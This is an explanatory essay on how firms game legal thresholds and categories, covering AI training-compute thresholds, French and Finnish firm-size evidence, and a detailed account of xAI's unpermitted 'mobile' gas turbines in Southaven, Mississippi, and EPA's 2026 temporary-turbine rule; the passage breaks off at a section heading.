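# Definitional gaming of threshold and classification rules in AI compute governance

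## What is definitional gaming, and why do legal lines invite it?

The AI company xAI has powered data centers with gas turbines, which led to a dispute over whether the turbines were "mobile" or "temporary" and so needed no air permit. Many AI rules similarly apply only to models, chips, companies or releases on one side of a legal line, and a lot of money can depend on which side that is.

Definitional gaming means arranging or describing an activity so that it falls outside a rule's wording while keeping most of what lawmakers meant to govern. It takes three forms. Redesign changes the thing itself just enough to fall outside the rule, as when a chipmaker slows one feature of a processor to bring it under an export limit and leaves the rest alone. Recounting changes what someone measures, adds up or times, as when a developer trains one model in two stages and reports each as a separate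 run. Relabelling puts an unchanged thing into a category with lighter duties, as when a company opens a model to the public but calls the launch a "research preview" because the duties begin at release.

### Numbers, categories and proxies

A threshold rule applies once a measured quantity passes a stated number. French firms, for example, must set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives) when they reach 50 employees. A classification rule applies according to the category a thing belongs to, as when US air law treats a fixed power plant differently from a portable engine. An exemption removes a group from a rule that would otherwise cover it, which creates another line at the edge of that group. Regulated parties mostly redesign or recount to avoid thresholds and relabel to avoid categories, though the two kinds of rule can mix. For example, whether a machine is "temporary"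 is a question of category, but settling it requires counting days.

Lawmakers who write a number into a law usually care about a risk they cannot measure directly, so they use a measurable quantity as a proxy for it. In AI law the leading proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part.

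Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that Nvidia's A100, a data-center processor capable of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. About 53,000 A100s would have to run at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 operations, the figure above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

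Heim and Koessler's case for basing thresholds on training compute starts from scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models trained with more compute make fewer errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. The practical advantages matter at least as much. A developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, whereas a test of the model has to wait until it is finished. A company that rents out the computers can check the total without learning how the model works. And since large totals are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

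Compute is still a rough proxy, since some models that took little compute may be dangerous and some that took a lot may be harmless. Algorithms also improve. The law-journal article cites research that equates the gain to doubling the compute budget every nine months, so developers can build increasingly capable models while staying below a fixed threshold. For these reasons, both works recommend using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, then using better evidence to decide what a developer must do.

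Heim and Koessler also count resistance to circumvention among the advantages of training compute. With a given model design and training method, a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability, and so some of the risk. They treat better algorithms as gradual technical progress, not evasion. This is a good argument about redesign, at least while methods stay the same. It doesn't apply to recounting or relabelling, where the developer performs the same operations and changes only the reported figure or the name of the activity.

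### The cost of crossing

A hypothetical example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a law imposes duties costing $10 million on every developer whose training run exceeds 100 units of compute, and nothing on anyone else. Each developer has a training run size it would choose without the law. Reducing the run below that size costs the developer $0.1 million multiplied by the square of the number of units given up, so small reductions cost little and larger ones cost disproportionately more.

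A developer that would have chosen 104 units can stop at 100. It loses $1.6 million but avoids $10 million in duties, so it comes out $8.4 million ahead. Moving below the line is profitable whenever the duties cost more than the move. A developer that wanted 110 units would break even, since ten squared times $0.1 million is $10 million. So every developer that would have chosen between 100 and 110 units stops at exactly 100, which leaves no models in between. Economists call such a jump in cost at a threshold a notch.

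Suppose instead that the cost of the duties starts at zero at 100 units and rises by $0.2 million for each further unit, reaching the same $10 million at 150. Dropping from 104 units to 100 would save the developer $0.8 million but cost it $1.6 million, so it would no longer make that cut. It would drop only to 103, which saves $0.2 million and costs $0.1 million, and the law would still cover its model.

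| Size the developer would choose | If duties arrive all at once | If duties rise gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 104 units | trains at 100, no duties | trains at 103, duties of $0.6 million |
| 108 units | trains at 100, no duties | trains at 107, duties of $1.4 million |
| 115 units | trains at 115, duties of $10 million | trains at 114, duties of $2.8 million |

Gradual duties do much less to deter a developer from changing only how it describes a run. Suppose a developer could spend $0.5 million in legal fees to report one run of 150 units as two runs of 75. It would avoid $10 million in costs under either schedule. Smoothing the duties removes the reward for small moves close to the line, but a new description can greatly reduce a large run's reported size.

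### Evidence from cars and payrolls

Firms do behave like the developers in the example. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied two American policies with sharp steps: the Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal tax on cars that burn a lot of fuel, and the fuel-economy labels required on new cars. They found that carmakers manipulate their fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for a lower tax or a better label.

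In the best-known case, a French firm that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with its own budget, set up a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and meet several other obligations. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year, and concentrated on manufacturing. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, meaning that the number of firms plotted against their size, both on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line. The French plot instead has a bulge just below 50 employees, then a valley, and then a second straight stretch that runs lower than the first.

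Their model uses that shape to estimate what the rule costs. A firm whose manager has ability α and who employs n workers at wage w earns αf(n) − wn if it has 49 workers or fewer, where f(n) is what n workers can produce. Above 49 it earns αf(n) − τwn − F, where τ raises the cost of every worker and F is a fixed cost. The width of the valley and the drop in the line identify τ and F. The estimated τ is 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, and the valley ends at about 59 workers. The estimated F is slightly negative, so the rule adds only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage to a firm's costs at the fiftieth worker. Even so, 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot fully adjust and 1.3% if they can.

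Many of those firms seem to have under-reported their headcount rather than stayed small. The headcount in the tax records is whatever the employer declares, so Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated it with the same definition from the payroll records that employers file for each worker. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to about 70% right at the threshold. Firms also tended to understate by just enough to report 49. Declaring one worker too few became suddenly common at 50 real employees, two too few at 51, and so on. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% once declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size did.

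*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), the longer working paper, explains how firms got away with under-reporting. A wrong headcount on the tax form carried no real penalty. The legal trigger for a works council was a different count, measured in full-time equivalents over many months. Calculating it required details of every contract that neither employees nor outside unions could see, and in practice the declared headcount was used instead.

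Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much. They pointed to fines, possible prison sentences and 2,190 state inspectors. They also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because those estimates rest mainly on the drop in the whole line above 50 and less on the spike. That defense may hold for part of their cost estimate, but it does not hold for the spike, since honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce errors of exactly the size needed to reach 49. The firms that under-reported also kept growing about as fast as comparable firms that did not.

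A Finnish payroll tax gives firmer evidence that a line can change real activity. From 1973 to 2009, employers with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than those below. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that this left 18% fewer firms above the line, and that the affected firms had about 10% less employment, capital and value added. The paper's prediction of firm sizes without the tax, made from data before its abolition, closely matched what happened afterwards. The shortfall reached firms more than eight times over the threshold, because a firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base, and the lost growth accumulates over decades. Counting only the firms just below a line can therefore badly understate its effect.

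### Adaptation, reliance and concealment

French firms responded to the 50-employee threshold in several ways, and only some of them were gaming. A firm that buys a machine instead of hiring a fiftieth person has adapted. It is smaller by the law's own measure and declares its true workforce, and Garicano and colleagues describe staying small as a legal way to avoid the duties. A firm that has 53 people on the payroll and declares 49 has concealed a fact. The remedy is inspection and penalties rather than better wording, because the firm has not exploited a gap in the definition.

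Gaming lies between the two. Garicano and colleagues discuss a business that wants to reach 50 employees and splits into two companies of 25 under the same owner. Every number it reports is true, but it still has the workforce the law was written for. They found the same break in their results among stand-alone firms, so such splitting could not fully explain it. The break became weaker when they combined subsidiaries into groups, which may mean that some groups had split to stay below 50.

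A company can also break a rule by relying in good faith on a regulator's answer. It describes its plant fully, the regulator replies that no permit is needed, and the company builds. If a court later disagrees, the company was wrong about the law but had not tried to get around it. Its position then depends largely on whether it disclosed everything relevant and whether the official had the authority to answer. Motive is hard to prove in any of these cases, so it is easier to ask whether the risk fell along with the number and whether the regulator knew the facts.

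### Precise rules and open standards

A lawmaker could respond to gaming by replacing a numerical threshold with a requirement such as "reasonable care with highly capable models". Legal theorists call the precise kind of law a rule and the open kind a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when someone gives the law its content. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, so rules usually take more work to write. A judge or regulator does it for a standard afterwards, so standards take more work to interpret and apply. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to follow it. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude and a standard can involve many considerations.

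When a rule is easy to apply, honest firms can readily obey it, but less honest firms can also readily see how close they are to the limit. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used the phrase "creative compliance" for conduct that keeps to the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. McBarnet's *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010) later examined the role of legal work in the banking crisis. A standard makes creative compliance riskier because a firm cannot safely stop just short of a limit it cannot locate.

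However, firms that do not want to game the rule face the same uncertainty, and they will ask the regulator for guidance. If that guidance contains numbers, it restores a fixed threshold. A standard also gives firms a new opportunity for gaming, because they know what a precaution would cost and the regulator often does not. A firm can therefore claim that a safeguard is unreasonably expensive when it simply does not want to adopt it. A developer whose training run exceeds a fixed number cannot make that argument and will instead look for another way to count the compute.

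## How did a gas plant in Mississippi come to be called mobile and temporary?

xAI's turbines raised the question of whether a very large generator on a trailer counts as a power plant or as a portable generator under the US Clean Air Act. A power plant is a stationary source: a fixed installation that emits pollution and may need a permit before anyone builds it. A portable generator is usually a nonroad engine, which the law groups with cars and trucks as a mobile source. Regulators control mobile sources mainly through emission standards on the manufacturer, so a company that parks one on its land needs no permit for the site.

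Each state writes its air permit rules into a state implementation plan, which becomes enforceable in federal court once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it. Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of the common air pollutants, whatever its size, unless it fits one of fifteen listed exemptions. A source that could emit 250 tons or more of any one of those pollutants in a year counts as major, and its owner must do much more. The main duties, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI, are to install the best available control technology, to show by modeling that the plant will not push pollution in the surrounding air past federal limits, and to open the application to public comment.

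On August 22, 2025, xAI's subsidiary applied for a permit for a later set of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. It received the permit on March 11, 2026, more than six months later. The mobile label let a company in a hurry to switch on a data center avoid a similar wait.

### Memphis

The label first came up across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its Colossus 1 data center and ran gas turbines before it had any air permits for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group that now represents the NAACP, counted 35 turbines there, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Shelby County, which handles air permits for the city, let the turbines run for 364 days without a permit. Local officials argued that the turbines were nonroad engines, a reading the NAACP calls a loophole. In July 2025 the county issued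 a permit for 15 of them.

The 15 permitted turbines in Memphis are Solar SMT-130s, which generate 13 megawatts each. The county's permit limits their emissions and requires selective catalytic reduction, which breaks down smog-forming nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. xAI then installed the same model across the state line in Southaven, less than ten miles away. Mississippi exempted it as a mobile source, although the county had treated it as a stationary one. xAI and Mississippi would say the Memphis turbines were permanent and the Southaven ones temporary. But the exhaust is the same either way, so this is a fairly pure case of relabelling.

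### The state's two-paragraph reply

In July 2025 MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, bought land in Southaven about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in the Memphis area. On July 25 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about plans to build "energy resources" there, beginning with temporary gas turbines. The department replied in two paragraphs on July 29. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the core of the reply. The department considered each turbine "mobile" because it would stay attached to "a portable unit (i.e., a flatbed trailer)", and "temporary" because xAI intended it to remain on the site for less than 12 months. It concluded that the turbines needed no permit as long as both conditions held.

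Three turbines were on the site by August 1.

Both conditions, whether a turbine sits on a trailer and how long xAI intends to keep it there, apply to each turbine separately, and neither limits how many turbines xAI may bring. The permit rule instead applies its 250-ton threshold for a major source to everything the plant could emit. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That averages 64 tons per turbine, well below the threshold, but the total is almost seven times the threshold.

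The second condition also depended on xAI's stated intentions. The NAACP's lawyers complain that this replaces a permit with "a pinky swear". That is a little unfair to the department, which could in principle have enforced the 12-month condition. How firmly it would do so became clear only a year later.

### From 18 turbines to 69

xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, kept the department informed by email during 2025, and the plan grew with almost every message. On August 18 it reported three turbines on the site and a plan for 16. By September 6 the plan was for 17, and on September 10 it was for 18. (The NAACP's brief has all 18 in place by the end of August, which does not fit the September 10 email, in which the eighteenth was still to come.) By early November all 18 were supplying the data center. On December 11 the consultant announced nine more, due within a week, and said they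 would not run until they had pollution controls.

The NAACP sent xAI formal notice that it intended to sue on February 13, 2026, and filed suit on April 14. Aerial photographs from that day showed 33 turbines. The later counts come from the state regulator, in Mississippi Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* (2026); from court filings, in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026); and from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, in its *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. The last figure is in the state's order, described in a July report, Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

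| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 | xAI's consultant |
| November 2025 | 18 | xAI's consultant |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 46 | state regulator |
| June 2026 | 57 or 59 | court filings; Earthjustice |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | state regulator |

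In May 2026 the department told Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to notify it when adding "temporary-mobile" turbines. When asked whether there was any limit on how many the company could run without a permit, the department said it was "evaluating the situation". Mississippi Today also reports that xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand. This probably applies to the turbines added in 2026, since the emails in the complaint show that the state had advance notice of the nine that came in December.

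The first turbines reached their 12-month limit in August 2026. On July 30 the department and xAI agreed to retire all 69, starting on August 18, with most gone by April 2027 and the newest, which had started up in July, gone by July 14, 2027. In 2025 the department had limited the exemption to turbines that stayed under 12 months, but the order let 13 stay longer without a permit, three of them by as much as five months. xAI had asked for the extension because supply problems were delaying the 41 permanent turbines covered by its March permit. The department would not explain its decision beyond what the order contained.

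xAI's account is that the turbines are a bridge. In a statement on the day of the order the company said it was "rapidly removing" the mobile units as it brought a 1.2-gigawatt permitted plant online, and that it was investing in emission controls and noise reduction. The permitted plant does exist on paper, although the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed against its permit in April. So xAI was not trying to avoid permits for good. It wanted to run turbines during the months when the law would have had it wait.

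### What stood on the site

The physical description comes from the plaintiffs, whose engineer relied on manufacturers' specifications, photographs and the consultant's emails. An installed SMT-130 is 14 feet tall and almost 100 feet long, and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. The larger M35 weighs over 400,000 pounds. The NAACP says the units stand on concrete pads, with gas, water and electrical lines running to each, and that xAI has installed 17 transformers and put up three buildings, probably to house switches. The first 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for about 400,000 homes.

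The emission figures are estimates of what the plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year. Nobody has measured its actual emissions at the stacks, and they may well be lower. Comparing the estimates with 250 tons is still right because the law uses the same quantity, potential to emit, to decide whether a source is major.

The NAACP's engineer estimates that 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and 33 turbines 2,508 tons. The six turbines added in the spring of 2026 therefore account for about 775 tons, which is three times the threshold and slightly more than the 743 tons reported by the area's next-largest industrial source. By November the plaintiffs' estimate for the whole plant had passed 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

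xAI's consultant told the state that the plant's SMT-130 turbines were running with catalytic reduction and the larger TM2500s with water injection, which lowers nitrogen oxides by cooling the flame. Of the 33 turbines, the NAACP accepts that the 14 smallest have appropriate controls for smog-forming pollution but says the 19 larger ones do not. The turbines had no permit, so no permit limits applied to any of them.

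xAI's own permit application allows a rough estimate of how much difference this made. The company's modeling has the permitted plant emitting almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If that plant delivers the promised 1.2 gigawatts, it will emit about 0.35 tons per megawatt of capacity, while the first 27 temporary turbines could emit about 3.5 tons. The two figures come from opposing sides and may rest on different assumptions about running hours. Still, a tenfold gap is about what one would expect, since EPA says that catalytic systems often aim to remove more than 90% of nitrogen oxides. The label spared xAI the wait, and the neighbors seem to have received most of the pollution that a permit would have prevented.

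### Is a turbine on a trailer a mobile source?

One of Mississippi's fifteen exemptions covers "mobile sources", but the plan does not define the term. The NAACP therefore relies on EPA's regulations, which define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad engine or a nonroad vehicle. The turbines do not propel themselves or carry anything, so they are neither motor vehicles nor nonroad vehicles. The exemption can apply only if they are nonroad engines.

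A nonroad engine is an internal combustion engine that meets several conditions. The decisive one is that the engine is not subject to the standards EPA sets under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act. These standards, called new source performance standards, set minimum emission requirements for each type of new stationary source. Congress and EPA thus kept the two systems separate, so an engine already governed by a stationary-source standard cannot also be nonroad.

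EPA's Section 111 standard for combustion turbines covers those that take in at least ten million British thermal units of heat an hour, or about 2.9 megawatts. The smallest turbines at Southaven generate 13 megawatts of electricity. Since no turbine can produce more energy than it takes in, every unit must take in at least four times that much heat. This calculation doesn't depend on the plaintiffs' expert. If the standard applies, the turbines are not nonroad engines, so they are not mobile sources, and the exemption does not cover them.

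The NAACP's argument depends on the turbines being stationary, because the standard covers only *stationary* combustion turbines. EPA's definition includes a turbine that generates electricity on a parked trailer. A turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", and EPA adds that the turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability". EPA adopted this wording in 2006, nineteen years before the state's letter, and in January 2026 it added that it has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

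The state's reading had some basis, however. A contractor's generator on a cart also stays in place while it runs, and it counts as a nonroad engine. Someone reasoning by analogy from the law on small generators would arrive at roughly what the department wrote. The analogy fails because EPA wrote a separate rule for turbines, which the department's letter did not discuss.

### Does it matter that the turbines were temporary?

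The state's second ground is weaker than its first, because none of the fifteen exemptions depends on how long a source will stay. The NAACP also points out that Mississippi's plan has a provision for temporary facilities that, instead of exempting them, lets the state's Permit Board issue a permit for the whole state or for several areas, so that its limits still apply when the equipment moves.

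The department told Mississippi Today in 2025 that federal requirements for "mobile" turbines did not apply to "temporary" ones, which at the time meant those running for less than a year. The one-year figure very likely comes from the federal definition of a nonroad engine, under which a portable engine loses its nonroad status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months. That would also explain Memphis's 364 days. But moving within 12 months is only one condition of the exemption. The engine must also be of the right kind, and a turbine that a stationary-source standard already covers is not, however short its stay. Both regulators seem to have treated a necessary condition as sufficient.

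The word "temporary" could help xAI in another way. Federal rules forbid a company to "begin actual construction" of a major source without a permit, and they define that phrase as on-site work "of a permanent nature" on equipment that emits pollution. A company could argue that bringing in a trailer is not construction. The NAACP anticipated this argument in its brief. The plaintiffs say that the concrete slabs, exhaust stacks and lines to each turbine are the same sort of work as the foundations and underground pipework that the federal definition lists as examples.

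This evidence is good but not conclusive. Concrete costs more than gravel or timber mats and lasts longer, as the NAACP says, which suggests that xAI expected to generate power at this address for years. The company said so itself when it applied for a permit for permanent turbines there. But the state's exemption applied to individual trailers, and the concrete does not prove that any one of them would stay for years. The distinction means little to the neighbors, since a site that swaps its turbines every eleven months pollutes as much as one that keeps them. The NAACP's lawyers call this swapping "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

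### The case for xAI and the state

xAI's strongest point is that it asked first. Its vice president wrote to the regulator before the first turbine arrived, and the regulator replied in writing that no permit was necessary. The company then built. In its motion to dismiss, which it filed in June 2026, xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and exempt and that it had relied on the state's view. The state stood by it. In a letter that appears in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, a news report from that month, Governor Tate Reeves wrote that the department had "determined" that the temporary turbines were mobile sources and so outside the Act's permitting requirements.

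Companies have to be able to rely on such answers to some extent. State agencies issue most air permits, and a business that could not trust its permitting agency would have to sue for a ruling before building anything. Unlike the French firms that declared 49 employees when they had 53, xAI did not hide what it was doing, at least in 2025, and if it was gaming the definition, it did so with the regulator's agreement.

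xAI also told the court that stopping the turbines would significantly disrupt its AI services, according to a report on Webull, a trading site. The Justice Department intervened on the company's side, citing the military's use of xAI's models.

xAI's reliance on state officials is a better excuse for its earlier turbines than for its later ones. The NAACP stresses that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, so an owner who builds without a required permit has broken the law whatever a state official said. Good faith can still lower a penalty, and xAI's claim to it looks reasonable for the first 18 turbines, even if a company with specialist consultants might have been expected to find the definition of a stationary turbine. The claim looks considerably weaker for the later ones. By mid-February 2026, when the plant had 27 turbines, EPA had published its statement about portable turbines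 and the NAACP had sent xAI a detailed notice of the alleged violations. xAI then added 42 more turbines.

### The ruling of October 30, 2026

Judge Debra M. Brown of the federal district court for northern Mississippi denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30, 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes her as holding that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (state implementation plan). Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but did not consider herself bound by it, and that she applied the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP could not sue and that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional.

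The decision leaves open whether xAI broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would add up to a violation. xAI can still contest the facts, such as the emission figures and what it built on the site. But whether a trailer makes a turbine mobile is almost entirely a question of law, and Brown has answered it. Unless she or a higher court revises that answer, xAI has lost its main argument for not needing a permit. Her one-sentence summary of the ruling does not mention "temporary", which was hardly necessary because the state's plan has no exemption for short stays and the 12-month limit matters only to engines that already qualify as nonroad.

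If the NAACP wins, the court can order xAI to stop running the turbines until it has permits and controls, and can impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one that lasts a full year. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continues, and xAI added more units after that. As of November 22, Earthjustice's page on the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, listed nothing later than the October 30 decision. The state's schedule allows the last of the temporary turbines to run until July 14, 2027.

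## How does air-pollution law stop temporary status from being renewed without end?

A time limit on a machine does little if the owner can replace the machine with another. Mississippi allowed each Southaven turbine to stay for less than 12 months and set no conditions on what could replace it. On January 15, 2026, while those turbines were running, EPA published *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, a national rule for gas turbines that is mostly about emission limits but includes a category for temporary turbines. For that category, EPA tried to write a time limit that owners cannot keep renewing.

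### What temporary status is worth

The new category is much narrower than the exemption xAI relied on. A temporary turbine is still a stationary source, and its owner still needs any construction permit that the site requires. Temporary status relaxes only the Section 111 emission standards and the requirements for proving that a turbine meets them. Owners of other turbines have to test the exhaust regularly or monitor it continuously. The owner of a temporary turbine can instead keep on site the record of a test from the past five years and the manufacturer's guarantee that the exhaust will contain no more than 25 parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides when the turbine burns natural gas.

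Some owners also get a looser limit. A new medium-sized turbine (very roughly 5 to 85 megawatts) normally has to meet a limit of 15 ppm if it runs at more than 45% of its capacity over 12 months. A temporary one has to meet only 25 ppm. EPA expected few temporary turbines to run that much, since they spend time in storage or in transit. That is reasonable for a generator that moves between storm-damaged towns, but a turbine that powers a data center may run day and night for two years. At 25 ppm, it emits two-thirds more than it would at 15 ppm.

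EPA created the temporary category because a permit can take longer to get than the emergency lasts. It had also already exempted portable boilers and piston engines from its stationary standards when they stayed only briefly, even though piston engines tend to pollute more than turbines for the same power. Critics objected to the rule as a whole. Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) quotes one of the group's attorneys calling it far weaker than the 2024 proposal, which would have required many more turbines to match the performance of catalytic controls. The final rule requires that only of large turbines that run often, so owners have less to gain from abusing temporary status than they would have had under the proposal.

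### How the 24-month limit works

A temporary turbine may stay at one location for up to 24 consecutive months. EPA had mentioned 12 months in its proposal, and commenters asked for 18 or 24. The period begins when the turbine starts operating at the site and includes any time it sits idle. EPA's definition requires both that the owner intend to keep the turbine there for 24 months or less and that the turbine actually leave by then. Mississippi's condition was based on xAI's stated intention.

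Under EPA's approach, a turbine that stays at a site for more than 24 months loses its temporary status from its first day there, so any failure to meet the ordinary standards during those months becomes a violation. If it lost that status only from month 25, its owner could put off meeting the ordinary standards until then. Instead, one extra day can turn two years of missing tests into violations. At the maximum daily penalty, a single violation lasting two years would come to about $91 million, though a court would probably impose far less.

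Regulators may not impose such a heavy penalty on an operator who is a month late. Mississippi's order of July 2026 let 13 turbines stay past the state's own 12-month limit, and xAI did not face that penalty. It is safer for owners who doubt they will leave on time to meet the ordinary standards from the start. EPA signed a correction, also in July 2026, to make clear that temporary status is optional.

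The rule has a replacement clause to stop owners from extending temporary status by swapping turbines. When one temporary turbine replaces another and does the same or a similar job, EPA adds their time together. If an owner removes a turbine after 20 months and installs another to power the same servers, the new one has four months of temporary status left. Temporary turbines may still stand in for permanent ones that are down for maintenance, which EPA regards as a normal use.

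Under a relocation clause, moving a turbine to another part of the site doesn't restart its temporary period if it still serves the same load, and "site" includes plants on contiguous land under common control. An owner with two sites ten miles apart might try swapping turbines between them every two years, so that each is new to its location. The replacement clause would cover the swap because each turbine would take over the other's function.

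The wording of the conditions still leaves gaps, though there is no record yet of anyone using them. A growing data center keeps adding servers, and a turbine that powers new servers replaces nothing, so it gets its own 24 months. An owner could bring in a second turbine in month 18, run both for a while and remove the older one in month 24. Whether the second had replaced the first would depend on which load it served, and on a shared electrical system the owner may be the only one who can tell. The conditions also don't state how long a turbine must be gone before it can return for a new 24 months.

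EPA excluded turbines that use more than 850 million British thermal units of heat an hour, roughly 85 megawatts of electricity, from the temporary category because they are hard to move and need more work on site. This cutoff does little to limit the size of a plant because it applies to each turbine separately. It would have excluded none of the first 27 turbines at Southaven, which averaged about 18 megawatts. Commenters worried about many temporary turbines running in one place and suggested capping their total emissions, but EPA left that to the authorities that issue permits.

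EPA does not require a temporary turbine to be portable. Some commenters wanted the status to cover equipment that crews install on site for a limited time, and EPA agreed that a portability test would add little once the other conditions applied. The test would also have led to arguments over what counts as portable. Without it, owners have no regulatory reason to put a turbine on a trailer.

### Where the clauses came from

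EPA had already put most of these safeguards in earlier rules. The 12-month limit on portable nonroad engines (40 CFR 1068.30) also counts the time of any replacement engine that does the same or a similar job. So even if Mississippi had been right to treat xAI's turbines as mobile, swapping one for another on day 364 would not have restarted the 12 months under the federal definition.

Section 60.41b defines a temporary boiler more strictly. The boiler must be movable, may stay only 180 days, and loses its status if the owner attaches it to a foundation.

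| | Nonroad engine (portable type) | Temporary boiler | Temporary turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stay | 12 months | 180 days | 24 months |
| Does a replacement's time count? | yes | yes | yes |
| Must the equipment be movable? | yes | yes | no |
| What the owner gains | manufacturer's standards in place of site rules | exemption from the boiler standard | simpler proof, sometimes a looser limit |

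The boiler definition also has a purpose test, under which a boiler loses its temporary status if the owner moves it to get around the time limit. EPA didn't apply this test to turbines. It would have helped with a turbine that leaves for two weeks and comes back, but an inspector would have had to show why the owner moved it.

The turbine rule incorporates a general ban on circumvention, section 60.12, which forbids owners to use equipment or processes that conceal a violation. The standard example is diluting exhaust with extra air so that the concentration of a pollutant looks lower. EPA also prevents this by stating the limits "at 15 percent O2" (oxygen), so readings are corrected to that oxygen level. Suppose a turbine's exhaust has 40 ppm of nitrogen oxides and 15% oxygen, and the owner mixes in an equal volume of fresh air, which is 20.9% oxygen. The reading falls to 20 ppm, but oxygen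 rises to 17.95%. The correction multiplies the reading by (20.9 − 15) ÷ (20.9 − measured oxygen), which here is 5.9 ÷ 2.95, or 2. The corrected figure is still 40 ppm, so nobody has to prove why the owner added air.

Section 63.4, part of EPA's separate rules on hazardous air pollutants, covers more than concealment. It bars an owner from escaping a standard by dividing a plant among nominal owners without a real change of control, or by splitting a reconstruction into phases to stay below the threshold for the stricter new-plant rules. Dividing a plant this way resembles the French firm that becomes two companies of 25. Neither section would have been much use against the mobile label in Southaven, because xAI concealed no emissions by calling its turbines mobile, and the dispute was about which rules applied.

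### The conditional exclusion

EPA considered exempting temporary turbines from the Section 111 standards entirely, as it does piston engines that stay less than 12 months. Those exempt piston engines count as nonroad engines, and their manufacturers must meet nonroad standards. EPA has no such standards for turbines of this kind. Because the nonroad definition excludes only engines that a Section 111 standard covers, a simple exemption would have made portable turbines nonroad engines with, as EPA put it, "no emission standards at all."

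So EPA's rule excludes a portable turbine from the stationary rules only if it meets the definition of a nonroad engine and is certified to meet nonroad emission standards. Nobody can use the exclusion until EPA writes those standards. The wording is also circular, because a turbine can't be a nonroad engine while the Section 111 standard covers it, and the standard covers it until it qualifies as a nonroad engine. EPA would presumably fix this when it wrote the new standards.

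The condition guarantees that some limit will always apply to each machine, but it doesn't preserve the site permit. EPA acknowledged that a certified turbine would no longer be part of the stationary source and that permitting requirements would not apply to its emissions. The law firm Clark Hill gives the same reading. A company could then run 50 certified turbines side by side without a permit covering their combined pollution.

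The January rule sets national standards, and its discussion of temporary turbines names no operator. Some press reports wrongly treated it as a finding that xAI had broken the law. Such a finding would have required an EPA enforcement action or a lawsuit. On portable turbines, the rule only restated EPA's existing position, so it did not close a loophole.

### Small triggers for a looser limit

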